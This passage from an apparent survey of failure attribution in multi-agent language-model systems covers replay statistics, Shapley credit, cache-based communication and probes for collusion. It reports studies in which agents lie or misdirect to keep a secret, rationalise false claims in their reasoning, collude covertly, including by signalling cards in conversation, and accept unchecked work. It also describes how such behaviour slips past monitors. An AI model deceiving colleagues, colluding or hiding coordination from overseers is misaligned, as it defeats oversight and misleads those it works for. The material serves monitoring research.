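Rerunning the system can also mislead, because the same agents may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the medicines chain fails on 15% of its attempts at a question. An engineer who changes an instruction after a failed run and tries the question again will see a success about 85% of the time, even if the change does nothing.

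*Repair or Resample?* (2026) took 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks and compared plain reruns with reruns in which an agent reflected on the failure or a critic gave feedback. With the same number of attempts, the feedback gave no advantage. Complete reruns also turned some successes into failures, so one successful rerun is poor evidence of a repair.

The statement that a correction "would have" saved the run therefore has to become a statement about probability. For a correction at step $t$, the effect is

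$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ unchanged})$$

In both terms, everything before step $t$ stays fixed and the agents rerun everything after it. *MASIF* (2026) makes this comparison by restoring a run at a suspect step, continuing once with the original step and once with a correction from another model, and comparing how often failed runs recover. In four configurations, substantially more runs recovered with the correction than with the original step.

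An engineer needs many reruns to estimate the effect of a correction on one particular failure. If 9 out of 10 corrected runs succeed and 4 out of 10 unchanged ones do, the estimated effect is 50 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 14 to 86. With 100 runs of each kind and the same proportions, it narrows to about 39 to 61. *DoVer* (2025) turns each suspicion about a failure into an edit and replays the run with that edit. Each intervention produces one new trace, so a success would be more convincing if the engineer repeated the intervention and also replayed the run several times without the edit for comparison.

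Even with plenty of reruns, the results need careful reading. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests a step without correcting it. The software keeps the run up to that step, lets the agent make the decision again, and runs everything that follows many times. Take the medicines chain in which the checker sees the extracts. Suppose that the searcher always finds the limit, the analyst omits it 30% of the time, and the checker overlooks the omission half the time. If the checker notices it, the analyst fixes the note and the run succeeds. For a run in which both made their mistakes, reruns would give:

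| Start again from | Kept from the failed run | Reruns that fail | Fall from the observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Nothing | 15% | 85 points |
| Analyst | Extracts | 15% | 85 points |
| Checker | Extracts and note | 50% | 50 points |
| Writer | Extracts, note and verdict | 100% | 0 points |

The searcher did nothing wrong, but its effect is as large as the analyst's because restarting from the searcher also reruns the analyst and the checker. Shah therefore ignores the size of the effect and looks for the last chance to save the run, meaning the latest step at which trying again still makes a clear difference. In this run, that is the checker's step. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the earliest decisive error, where the run first went wrong, which is the analyst's.

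The formula for $\Delta_t$ also tends to assign larger effects to later steps. Correcting the note raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, because the checker might have caught the omission anyway. Correcting the verdict raises it from 0% to 100%. The checker's effect looks larger partly because by then nothing else could have saved the run.

Shah has checked the method only on small artificial systems with known causes. The demonstrations use simulated tools because an agent that issues real refunds would issue them again when rerun.

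### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Blame concerns one failed run. An engineer may also want to know how much each agent contributes to the system's success in general, for example to decide whether the checker is worth its cost. The Shapley value, introduced earlier for the parts of an input, can divide the success rate among the agents. If $N$ is the set of $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is the success rate when only the agents in $S$ take part, agent $i$ receives

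$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the improvement from adding agent $i$ to a group $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly the agents in $S$ come before $i$ when all the agents join in random order.

Consider only the analyst and the checker. With neither of them, the system never succeeds. It succeeds 60% of the time with the analyst alone, 0% with the checker alone and 80% with both. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, give the simple form of the rule for two agents, which averages what an agent achieves alone and what it adds to the other:

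- Analyst: ½ × 60 + ½ × (80 − 0) = 70 points
- Checker: ½ × 0 + ½ × (80 − 60) = 10 points

The shares add up to the 80% that the pair achieves. A more obvious method is to remove one agent at a time and see how far the success rate falls. It falls by 80 percentage points without the analyst and by 20 without the checker, which makes 100 points of credit for a system that succeeds 80% of the time. The total is too high because removal credits each agent with all 20 of the points that they achieve only together, while the Shapley value credits each with 10.

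Removing an agent to measure its contribution can also give it too little credit. If two searchers always find the same leaflet, removing either one doesn't change the result, so both appear worthless. The Shapley value would divide the credit equally between them.

Blame for separate steps can be counted twice in the same way. Shah uses Shapley values to divide it. In one artificial test, a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about zero to the third, so the sum was close to the true total of 0.91. Testing the steps one at a time gave effects that added up to more than that total.

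With $n$ agents, there are up to $2^n$ groups to test, or 16 for four agents and 1,024 for ten. Each group needs repeated runs because outcomes vary, and at 20 runs per group, ten agents would require 20,480 runs. Engineers can instead sample some of the orders in which agents join a group, but the estimate is then less precise.

It is also unclear what the checker should do when there is no analyst to write a note. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the original run until the missing agent's first turn and then replacing that agent with a stand-in, such as a fixed reference model or an agent that does nothing. The remaining agents write new messages in response. The proposal is purely theoretical, with no experiments, and the choice of stand-in can change the answer considerably.

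Suppose the engineer replaces the missing analyst with a weaker model. The system now succeeds 30% of the time with neither of the original agents and 50% with the checker alone. It still succeeds 60% of the time with the analyst alone and 80% with both. The analyst's share becomes ½ × (60 − 30) + ½ × (80 − 50) = 30 points, and the checker's becomes ½ × (50 − 30) + ½ × (80 − 60) = 20. The real system hasn't changed, but the analyst's share has fallen from 70 points to 30 because the analyst is now compared with a weaker model instead of with no analyst. An agent's Shapley value means little unless the report also states what replaced the agent.

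### Reading contributions from a single run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid both the reruns and the stand-ins. Their method starts from a scoring guide that lists what a good answer should contain. For each listed item that appears in the answer, a language model traces the content back through the run and records which agents introduced it, carried it forward or transformed it. The software then works out which groups of agents were sufficient to support the item, drops any group that contains a smaller sufficient group, and converts the remaining groups into Shapley shares.

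In one example, agent B supplies a key piece of evidence and agent E turns it into the scored part of the answer. Agent C rewrites the evidence, but E doesn't need the rewritten version, so B and E each receive half the credit and C receives none.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions with a team of three agents. The exact Shapley calculation scored all seven possible groups of one or more agents and needed about 96 model calls per question. The new method used a single run and needed about 14 calls. Its rankings of the agents had a Kendall's τ of 0.81 with those from the exact calculation, where 1 means identical rankings. The corresponding values were 0.58 for removing one agent at a time and 0.48 for asking a model to divide the credit.

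The three agents worked independently on separate parts of each question, and the system then combined their results. Jiang and colleagues chose this arrangement because their theory guarantees agreement with the ordinary Shapley value when only the choice of agents matters, not the order in which they work. The guarantee does not apply to a chain such as the medicines system, where each agent's work depends on the previous agent's.

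For more complicated systems, they damaged one agent at a time and compared the resulting drop in score with that agent's credit from the undamaged run. Across four kinds of task, the rank correlation averaged 0.87 for moderate and severe damage and 0.61 for mild damage. Some agents contributed little content but could make the whole system fail if they went wrong. For example, a checker that approves a good note and adds nothing the writer uses may earn no credit for the answer, although wrongly rejecting the note would have stopped the answer from appearing.

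The method also relies on a model to draw the graph. Jiang and colleagues tested 160 of the recorded links by deleting the supposed source and running the receiving agent again, and 149 passed. This shows that most of the recorded links are real, but the test does not measure how many the model missed. When they repeated the analysis with four other models, three drew graphs that shared 10% or less of their links with the original. The rankings of the agents were much more stable, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.96. An engineer can therefore trust the order of the agents more than any particular link or exact share.

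The method doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. It can show that the dose limit in a good answer came from the searcher, but not whether a second searcher would have found the same leaflet. Failures caused by missing content are even harder to attribute. If an answer leaves out the dose limit, a scoring guide can deduct points for the omission, but the answer has no passage about the limit to trace back to an agent.

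## Whether the messages between agents show why they acted

An engineer who reads in the analyst's note that two medicines have no significant interaction will probably assume that the analyst drew this conclusion from the extracts and that the writer relied on it. Both assumptions are claims about causes, and the wording of the note doesn't prove either of them. Methods that assign blame by reading the log make similar assumptions.

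### The case for plain language

If one large model answered the patient directly, its judgement about the dose might exist only as numbers inside the network. The analyst agent has to write its judgement down because the writer agent can't receive it any other way. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how agents communicate, calls this readability the decisive advantage of plain language, since the messages also serve as an audit log.

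A single model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. But *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) cites a growing body of work in which models seem to settle on an answer before writing reasoning to justify it. A model can do this because everything it has already computed stays available while it writes. In the medicines chain, the analyst's note is an input to the writer's step as well as a description of the analyst's. The writer has no access to the analyst's internal computation, so it cannot use a judgement that the analyst left out of the note.

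*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control physical machines, describes an ideal in which each stage depends only on the stage immediately before it. The action then results from the written trace rather than from a separate process, and a reader can check each link separately, as a premise and a conclusion. A strict chain of agents comes close to this ideal by design.

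The argument has two gaps. First, the writer also sees the patient's question, and its model learned about many medicines in training, so it may write that a familiar pair is safe whatever the note contains. Second, the argument shows what the writer had to work with, but not why the analyst wrote the note as it did.

### Reasoning, messages and causes

An agent can produce two texts: its private reasoning, which the other agents usually do not see, and its message to them. Both may be wrong about why it acted. Suppose the analyst dismisses the dose limit as minor in its private reasoning and reports no significant interaction in its note, but it actually left the limit out because it was instructed to keep notes under 100 words. An engineer who trusted the reasoning would give the analyst more guidance about doses, and the note would still omit the dose limit.

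She can test each explanation by changing only the supposed cause and seeing whether the result changes. If a longer word limit brings the dose back in most reruns, the word limit was at least part of the cause. If she edits the private reasoning to call the dose essential and the note still omits it, the note probably didn't depend on that reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* also judges faithfulness by whether the answer changes accordingly when someone alters the justification. The engineer needs many reruns, as with corrections to failed runs. An unchanged result doesn't rule out the supposed cause, because a second cause may be enough to produce the same result on its own.

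*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense, to describe reasoning in which the available evidence supports each step. In its example, an agent correctly names the book series *Animorphs* after guessing, without evidence, that a phrase resembles one of the books. The reasoning is unfaithful by this definition, even though the guess may be what led the agent to its answer.

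There is good evidence that messages affect what the receiving agent does. In Sun and colleagues' office experiment, the wording of the handoff affected whether the executor took the forbidden action. The evidence that messages show why the sender acted is weaker, particularly when the sender has a reason to conceal something.

### Agents with a confidential reason

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) gave agents a motive they were not allowed to reveal. In a simulated company, personal agents divide up work over Slack on behalf of four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, are data scientists. One must take a task that involves working with Bob, and the other takes a second task. In private messages that their agents can read, both women have refused to work with Bob because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. The agents have instructions not to reveal or hint at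 anything private, but the agent chairing the discussion asks anyone who declines a task to state the actual obstacle.

An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or give up and take the first task. Taraz and colleagues ran the main experiment ten times with each of seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Each of the 70 runs had an agent for Alice and one for Carol, making 140 agents. Five went for the first task, which suited their employee's experience better. The other 135 tried to avoid Bob:

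- 41 made at least one false claim, for example that Alice was well prepared for the second task.
- 66 misdirected, meaning that they offered something true, such as a wish to learn, in place of the real reason.
- 28 did neither, and most of these simply declined to explain.

Disclosure was a separate measure because an agent could both mislead its colleagues and tell them the real reason. Of the 135 agents, 41 disclosed the real reason, usually by naming the pairing as the obstacle without giving details. The other 94 never stated it outright, so a colleague reading their messages would have found another reason or none. Most runs ended in deadlock, and only 16 of the 70 produced a valid assignment of tasks.

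GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model, labelled false claims and misdirection in two stages. It first read everything the agent had seen and sent, but not the agent's reasoning. It could label a claim false only if something the agent had already read contradicted it. It then read the reasoning before the flagged message and looked for an acknowledgement that the claim was false or that the stated reason was not the real one. Misdirection without such an acknowledgement did not count. Each stage ran three times and the majority decided; a person labelled the one case in which all three runs disagreed. A different model judged disclosure. People reviewed every sample labelled as a false claim or misdirection, although Taraz and colleagues think they have probably missed some cases.

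The private reasoning was more informative than the messages, but it was not a dependable record either. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. The other 21 did not, although they had read the fact that contradicted it. Of the 20 that acknowledged it, 18 then argued the doubt away, and 12 of the 18 ended up treating the false claim as true. Carol's agent first reasoned that calling her strong for the second task would contradict the evidence, and later concluded that doing so was "not a lie". Taraz and colleagues warn that a monitor searching for a stated intention to deceive would miss most of what they observed.

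The stated reasons also changed with the instructions, although the women's reason for avoiding Bob stayed the same. Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the 140 agents disclosed the real reason, compared with 29% under the ordinary instruction and 1% under a stricter one. The share of agents that neither made false claims nor misdirected fell from 38% to about 20% under either instruction. In a further test with 100 agents, adding an instruction never to lie barely changed the number of false claims, but the number made without any acknowledgement rose from 9 to 16.

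These counts depend on a judgement about the agents' real reason. Another experiment checked that judgement by removing the motive. A colleague called George asks for Alice's help at four o'clock, and soon afterwards Bob proposes a meeting at the same time, his only free slot. In eight of ten runs with the private refusal in place, GPT-5.6 Sol cited George's appointment as a fixed reason not to take the task with Bob. Without the refusal, agents usually asked George to reschedule and took the task, so the appointment, though real, was not what kept Alice from working with Bob.

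Three of the other models used this excuse in at most two of ten runs. One of them was Kimi K3, whose agents had all made false claims or used misdirection in the main experiment, so a model may mislead rarely in one situation and often in another.

Taraz and colleagues designed this single scenario so that agents would lose something by being honest, and they do not claim that its rates apply elsewhere. The two agents in each run also influence each other, so the 140 agents are not independent observations. The analyst in the medicines chain has no secret to keep, but an agent that negotiates for a person often will have one, and the person may want it kept. The messages of such an agent are therefore weak evidence, on their own, of why it acted.

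Outside researchers cannot always read agents' private reasoning instead of their messages. Taraz and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do not expose their raw reasoning, so nobody outside the companies could check what those agents had acknowledged in it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

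### Communication without words

In some systems, agents replace written messages with data that a language model already produces as it processes text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state, which combines information about that token with information from earlier ones. Each layer also computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is, and takes information from that token's value. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

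An agent can pass on either its hidden states or its cache. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender transmits the hidden states from its last layer, and an adapter prepares them for the receiver. LatentMAS, from *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), transmits the cache. According to *SkillMem* (2026), each LatentMAS agent reasons for several steps by feeding its hidden state back into the model instead of choosing a word. It then adds the results to the cache it received and passes the whole cache on. Only the last agent writes text.

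In *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), software joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's own instructions, layer by layer, and renumbers the positions so that the two form one continuous sequence. The receiver then continues almost as if it had read everything the sender read. Without a trained translator, this works only if both agents use the same model.

With written messages, the sender has to generate the text one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it. Passing on a cache removes the second job, and it removes the first as well if the sender writes nothing. Jin and colleagues report that their system needed roughly a quarter to a third of the tokens and time of text-based systems. The drawback is size. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, measured about 279 megabytes of cache per question. Liu gives the condition for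 saving time:

$$t_{\text{saved}} > t_{\text{setup}} + \frac{S}{B} + t_{\text{align}} + t_{\text{inject}}$$

Here $S$ is the amount of data and $B$ is the speed of the connection. The other terms on the right are the times needed to set up the transfer, adapt the data to the receiver and insert it. Sending 279 megabytes at one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 seconds, so the method suits agents on the same machine better than agents connected over a network.

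A cache may also preserve details that a written message would lose. Jin and colleagues placed an extra instruction in the middle of long documents, and the receiving agent followed it 73.3% of the time when it got a cache and 15.6% when it got text. If the medicines chain worked like LatentMAS, the extracts would reach the writer inside the accumulated cache, so the analyst could not lose the dose limit by omitting it from a note. But the writer might still overlook the limit, and an engineer would then have no note to compare with the extracts.

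When agents pass each other a cache instead of text, there is no transcript, because they never turn their intermediate steps into words. Engineers can store the cache and use it to repeat the receiver's step, but they can't read it. The execution graph still has an arrow from the analyst agent to the writer agent, but the data passed between them is only numbers.

### Swapping the caches

When a system with relayed caches does well, its designers tend to credit the information in them. Another possibility is that the receiver benefits from having some well-formed cache, whichever question it came from. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separated the two by letting the sender finish and then giving the receiver the cache from a different question. The quantity of interest is

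$$\tau = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{own cache}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{another question's cache})$$

If $\tau$ is zero, accuracy did not depend on which question the cache came from. Other comparisons used a cache filled with zeros, or one from a sender that had read irrelevant facts in the same format.

They first used a task the receiver could not solve alone. The sender read four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word. The receiver saw only a question asking which of the four names went with a given word, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time. They tested three systems: LatentMAS; KVComm, which relays the cache from only some of the model's layers; and C2C (Cache-to-Cache), which uses a trained component to translate one model's cache for another. The table combines three rounds of 500 questions for each condition, all with Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

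| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache for its own question | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Cache for another question | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Cache with irrelevant facts | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Cache filled with zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |
| The facts as text | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS conveyed the facts perfectly. When the receiver was given the cache from another question, its accuracy fell below chance because about 64% of its answers matched the other question's facts. Its answers therefore depended on the contents of the cache, even when those contents were wrong. The pattern was similar in four other models, although Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only about 85% accuracy with the correct cache.

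KVComm relayed 11 of the model's 36 layers and conveyed some of the facts, with $\tau$ at 9 percentage points. For C2C, $\tau$ was 0.3 points and changed sign between rounds, so the audit detected no transfer of the facts. C2C's receiver still did much better with a translated cache than with zeros, so a researcher who compared only those two conditions might have concluded that the facts had been transferred.

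Cheng and colleagues tested each system in only one configuration and had to adapt KVComm's method to their model. They do not conclude that C2C's published gains are spurious.

They then gave LatentMAS standard questions from school mathematics, science and, for one model, medical examinations, which the receiver could often answer by itself. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and subject, they could rule out an effect larger than 2.8 percentage points in either direction from swapping the cache, a threshold taken from the average gain over text reported for LatentMAS. On the medical questions, accuracy was 75.2% with the correct cache and 74.8% with another question's. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, so the cache gave nearly all of its benefit even when it came from another question. Only one of the seven combinations showed a detectable advantage for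 the correct cache, of 1.5 points. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no advantage but could not rule out an effect larger than 2.8 points.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, independently made the same kind of swap and got less uniform results. On school mathematics, a smaller model scored 5.2 points higher with the correct cache than with another question's, while a larger model scored 2.3 points lower. Cheng and colleagues found differences of 1.5 and 0 points with the same two models. Cheng and colleagues' estimates deserve more weight here because they used 500 questions in each of five rounds, while Zhang and Emu used 100 questions for one model and 60 for the other.

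On a harder mathematics benchmark, however, Zhang and Emu's smaller model gained 15 points from receiving a cache, and 6.7 of those points depended on the cache being the right one. The cache's content may therefore matter on ordinary tasks too, if they are hard enough that the receiver needs help.

An arrow in the execution graph shows that one agent received another's output, but the receiver may not have used its specific content. Engineers can test whether a written message mattered by replacing it with a different one, as they can with hidden messages. If the writer agent receives a note about two other medicines and still gives the patient the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on the original note. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) makes such tests easier by keeping each agent's draft separate, so researchers can replace a hidden message without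 disturbing the receiver's own work.

### Making hidden messages readable

One approach is to translate the numbers back into words. Looking up the token nearest to each hidden state recovers only fragments. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a trained decoder and checks whether every expected intermediate result appears in the decoded text in the right order. This happened for only about half of the questions, though that was more than with any of the methods it was compared with. The paper also tests faithfulness with pairs of questions that differ in one intermediate value. The decoded text usually contained the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than with the other methods. However, these results are for one model working alone. Researchers can also use probes on activations to look for particular information without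 translating everything.

Another approach is to send words alongside the numbers. *HyLaT* (2026) proposes a protocol with a text channel and a hidden channel. The protocol requires two stages of training. A single model first learns to produce mixed messages, then several agents learn to exchange them, so builders can't use a ready-made model as it is.

Brito and Baquero had each specialist agent send a short written statement with its cache. On 65 questions whose evidence was divided among the specialists, this gave 22 exactly correct answers, compared with 15 for text alone. But the statement may not match the cache, and someone who tampers with the cache can leave the statement unchanged. A digital signature can reveal a change made after sending, but not whether the statement describes the cache accurately.

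Liu sees the field settling on plain language for final answers and justifications, and hidden channels for the intermediate exchanges between agents. In the medicines chain, this would keep the answer to the patient readable but remove the analyst's note, where the dose limit disappeared.

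## Reading the internal states of several agents

When the analyst's note omits the dose limit, an engineer cannot tell from the note whether the model failed to detect the limit or detected it and left it out. She may be able to find out from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from activations whether a particular property is present.

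Researchers have also used probes to look for collusion, in which some agents secretly work together towards an outcome the operator did not approve. The probes are very good at identifying agents told to collude, but much of that success seems to come from detecting the instructions.

### From one agent to a group

To build a probe for dose limits, the engineer would record activations while the model reads many leaflets, half of them with a limit. Training then finds a weight for each number, so that leaflets with a limit tend to get a higher score:

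$$s = \mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{d} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, rescaled to a common average and spread, and $\mathbf{d}$ is the list of weights. The probe is called linear because it only multiplies and adds. If the score is high when the analyst starts writing, the model's internal state probably still contained information about a limit. This doesn't show that the model used the information. The probe may also have learned another difference between the two sets of leaflets, such as length if those with a limit were longer.

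In a system of several agents, the property of interest may belong to a group of agents rather than to any one of them. Suppose the searcher and the analyst both favour one manufacturer's products. This could be coincidence or coordination, and either agent's activations alone might not show which. A monitor therefore has to combine information from several agents, usually without knowing which ones to suspect. There are $2^n - n - 1$ possible groups of two or more among $n$ agents, which is 11 for four agents and 247 for eight.

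### A benchmark for collusion

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, built a benchmark called NARCBench to test such monitors. Each scenario has four agents and runs in two versions, one with only honest agents and one in which two agents have private instructions to collude. The benchmark has three parts:

- Core contains 50 committee decisions from 17 fields, such as which of two patients should receive a liver.
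- Transfer contains 36 scenarios from six other kinds of work, including code review and news writing.
- Stego contains 20 sessions of blackjack in which one agent passes information about the cards to a partner during ordinary conversation.

The researchers trained their probes only on Core. They kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. They recorded activations at the end of each agent's public messages. They did this separately for four open-weight models and compared five ways of combining the agents' data into one score per run.

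The table gives the results on Transfer as AUROC, which is the chance that a collusive run gets a higher score than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

| Method | What the run's score is based on | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest agent score | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
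| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier using the scores' average, variance, range and Deception Split | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier using all the agents' activations, in order of their scores | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between the activations of each pair of agents | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The best method reached 1.00 on Core and at least 0.99 on Stego with every model. Transfer was harder, and no method did best throughout. Activation Alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS-20B and no better than guessing for Qwen3-32B. (GPT-OSS-20B's figures cover only three of the six kinds of work, because it produced no usable collusion in the others.)

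Rose and colleagues expected this from statistical theory. If honest and collusive runs each followed one known pattern, a likelihood ratio test would catch at least as much collusion as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. The ratio divides the probability of the observed scores under collusion by their probability under honesty. But collusion can follow many patterns, since any group of agents may take part and the signal may be strong or weak. No known test is best for all of these patterns, and Rose and colleagues think none is likely to exist.

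For example, suppose honest agents' scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If one agent scores 4 and the others 0, the highest score reveals the collusion. If all four agents score 2, no single score is very unusual, but an average of 2 is very unusual for four honest agents. Deception Split still gives 0 because the agents do not differ. The same problem arises over time. A monitor should use the highest score if collusion is rare but obvious, and the sum of the scores if it is frequent but faint.

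The results also depend on group size. With eight Qwen3-32B agents, two of them colluding, Peak Suspicion's AUROC on Transfer fell from 0.84 to 0.51 and Deception Split's from 0.88 to 0.58.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of the collusive Transfer runs at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of honest runs. If one run in 1,000 involved collusion, 100,000 runs would produce 38 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The 38% is itself a rough estimate, because Transfer has only 36 honest runs.

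Models that read the transcripts did worse than the probes on Stego unless they were given relevant examples. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 collusive sessions when given examples from Core and all 20 when given examples of collusion at cards, with no false alarms in either case. The transcripts therefore contained enough evidence to detect the collusion, but the probes detected it without any examples of collusion at cards.

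### Agents with no instruction to collude

Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on a set-up by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which nobody tells the agents to collude. Two agents must accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault limits what they can send, so neither can check the work properly. Some agents accepted it anyway, and Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications and later reflections, and found the coordination stated in only 2 of the 229 rounds.

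If the agents were coordinating, a person who read those texts would have missed almost all of it. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have just judged badly, in which case there was no coordination to mention. They also counted rounds in which only one agent colluded, although their definition of collusion requires at least two.

The probe results were inconclusive. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment reached 0.64, while the three methods that use only the agents' individual scores performed at chance. Those scores measure how closely an agent resembles agents instructed to collude, and agents that drift into accepting bad work may not resemble them.

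### What the probes detect

In NARCBench, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by reusing the Core scenarios with groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents. Their main comparison has 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 other episodes, some of which include agents that receive the same instruction and refuse it. They identify three pitfalls and propose a control for each:

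| Pitfall | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can see how the agents voted | Score every attempt, successful or not, before the vote | A rule that only looks at votes has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detects nothing before it |
| Only the colluders have the instruction | Include agents that refuse it, then score the messages again with the instruction removed | The best probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers falls from 1.00 to 0.61 |
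| The public conversation may contain little evidence | Measure how much a reader of the agents' public positions could detect | Such a reader catches 5% of attempts, compared with 86% for the best probe, at a 1% false-alarm rate |

Votes reveal collusion because an attempt counts as successful only if the colluders vote for their chosen option. Two language models that judged the transcripts also did worse before the vote, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.97 after it. It is less clear how much this affects the original results on Core. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scores runs after the vote, but Rose and colleagues say in one appendix that the Core activations come from the discussion rounds and in another that they come from the final phase. They discarded every Core attempt in which the colluders failed to vote as instructed, so their figures leave out failed attempts, which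 a monitor should also catch.

The refusers are the more serious problem for the original probes. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe in the same way as Rose and colleagues, it could not tell colluders from refusers (0.46). Before the vote, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 6% of attempts. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a second published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose internal state differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers.

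A new probe trained with refusers among the honest examples caught 86% of attempts and separated the two groups perfectly, but it may have relied on an extra sentence in the refusers' instructions saying that they had decided not to take part. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again, and the AUROC fell to 0.61. In repeats with another task and two other models, it stayed between 0.75 and 0.80, so some of the signal comes from something other than that sentence. The fall to 0.61 may also overstate how much the probe relied on the sentence, because its training included no contexts with the instructions removed.

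Another comparison avoids that difficulty by using runs in which agents were told to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the chosen option. The probe flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% when the agents acted on the instruction and 5% when they refused.

Transcript readers can get poor results even when they read well, as the low figure of 5% for public positions shows. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman call the 5% an upper bound, but the four ordinary text monitors in the same test caught between 10% and 25%. The 5% therefore limits only what a monitor can learn from the agents' positions, and their wording must contain other clues.

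### How much of the performance survives

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving all agents the same instruction and letting each one choose whether to take part. A probe trained on these choices therefore could not rely on the instruction to tell the agents apart. It separated agents that joined from those that refused in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. On the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed, its AUROC was 0.73.

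The activations therefore contain information about what an agent has decided, but the probe is a weak detector. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version caught 45% of attempts, and training on more examples did not help. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested the probe without an instruction to collude. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on honest agents' replies, then gave both the same honest prompt. The first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time in a pilot, and the second never did. The probe trained on instructed colluders distinguished the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, so it detects more than the wording of a prompt. But it may be responding to some trace of the training replies rather than to a goal. At its original threshold, it flagged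 every run that included the colluding copy, but it also wrongly flagged 21% of the runs with the honest copy.

Neither result shows that probes can find collusion that arises without instruction or training. On episodes that Shi, Zhang and Yang released, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that counts words reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Rose and colleagues found nearly the opposite, 2 in 229, with a set-up from the same study. How often agents put their coordination into words seems to depend heavily on the episodes and on which of the agents' texts researchers examine.

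### Concepts that two agents share

The J-space represents a model's internal state as a mixture of a few directions, each linked to a word that the model is disposed to produce. Agents that run on the same model have the same J-space, so researchers can compare them word by word. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) compared agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Core scenarios. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their strongest words. When the same 100 agents had honest instructions, 33 did. In 35 of 50 collusive runs, the two colluders shared such a word that neither of the other agents had. Any pair of agents shared a word in this way in only 4 of 50 honest runs.

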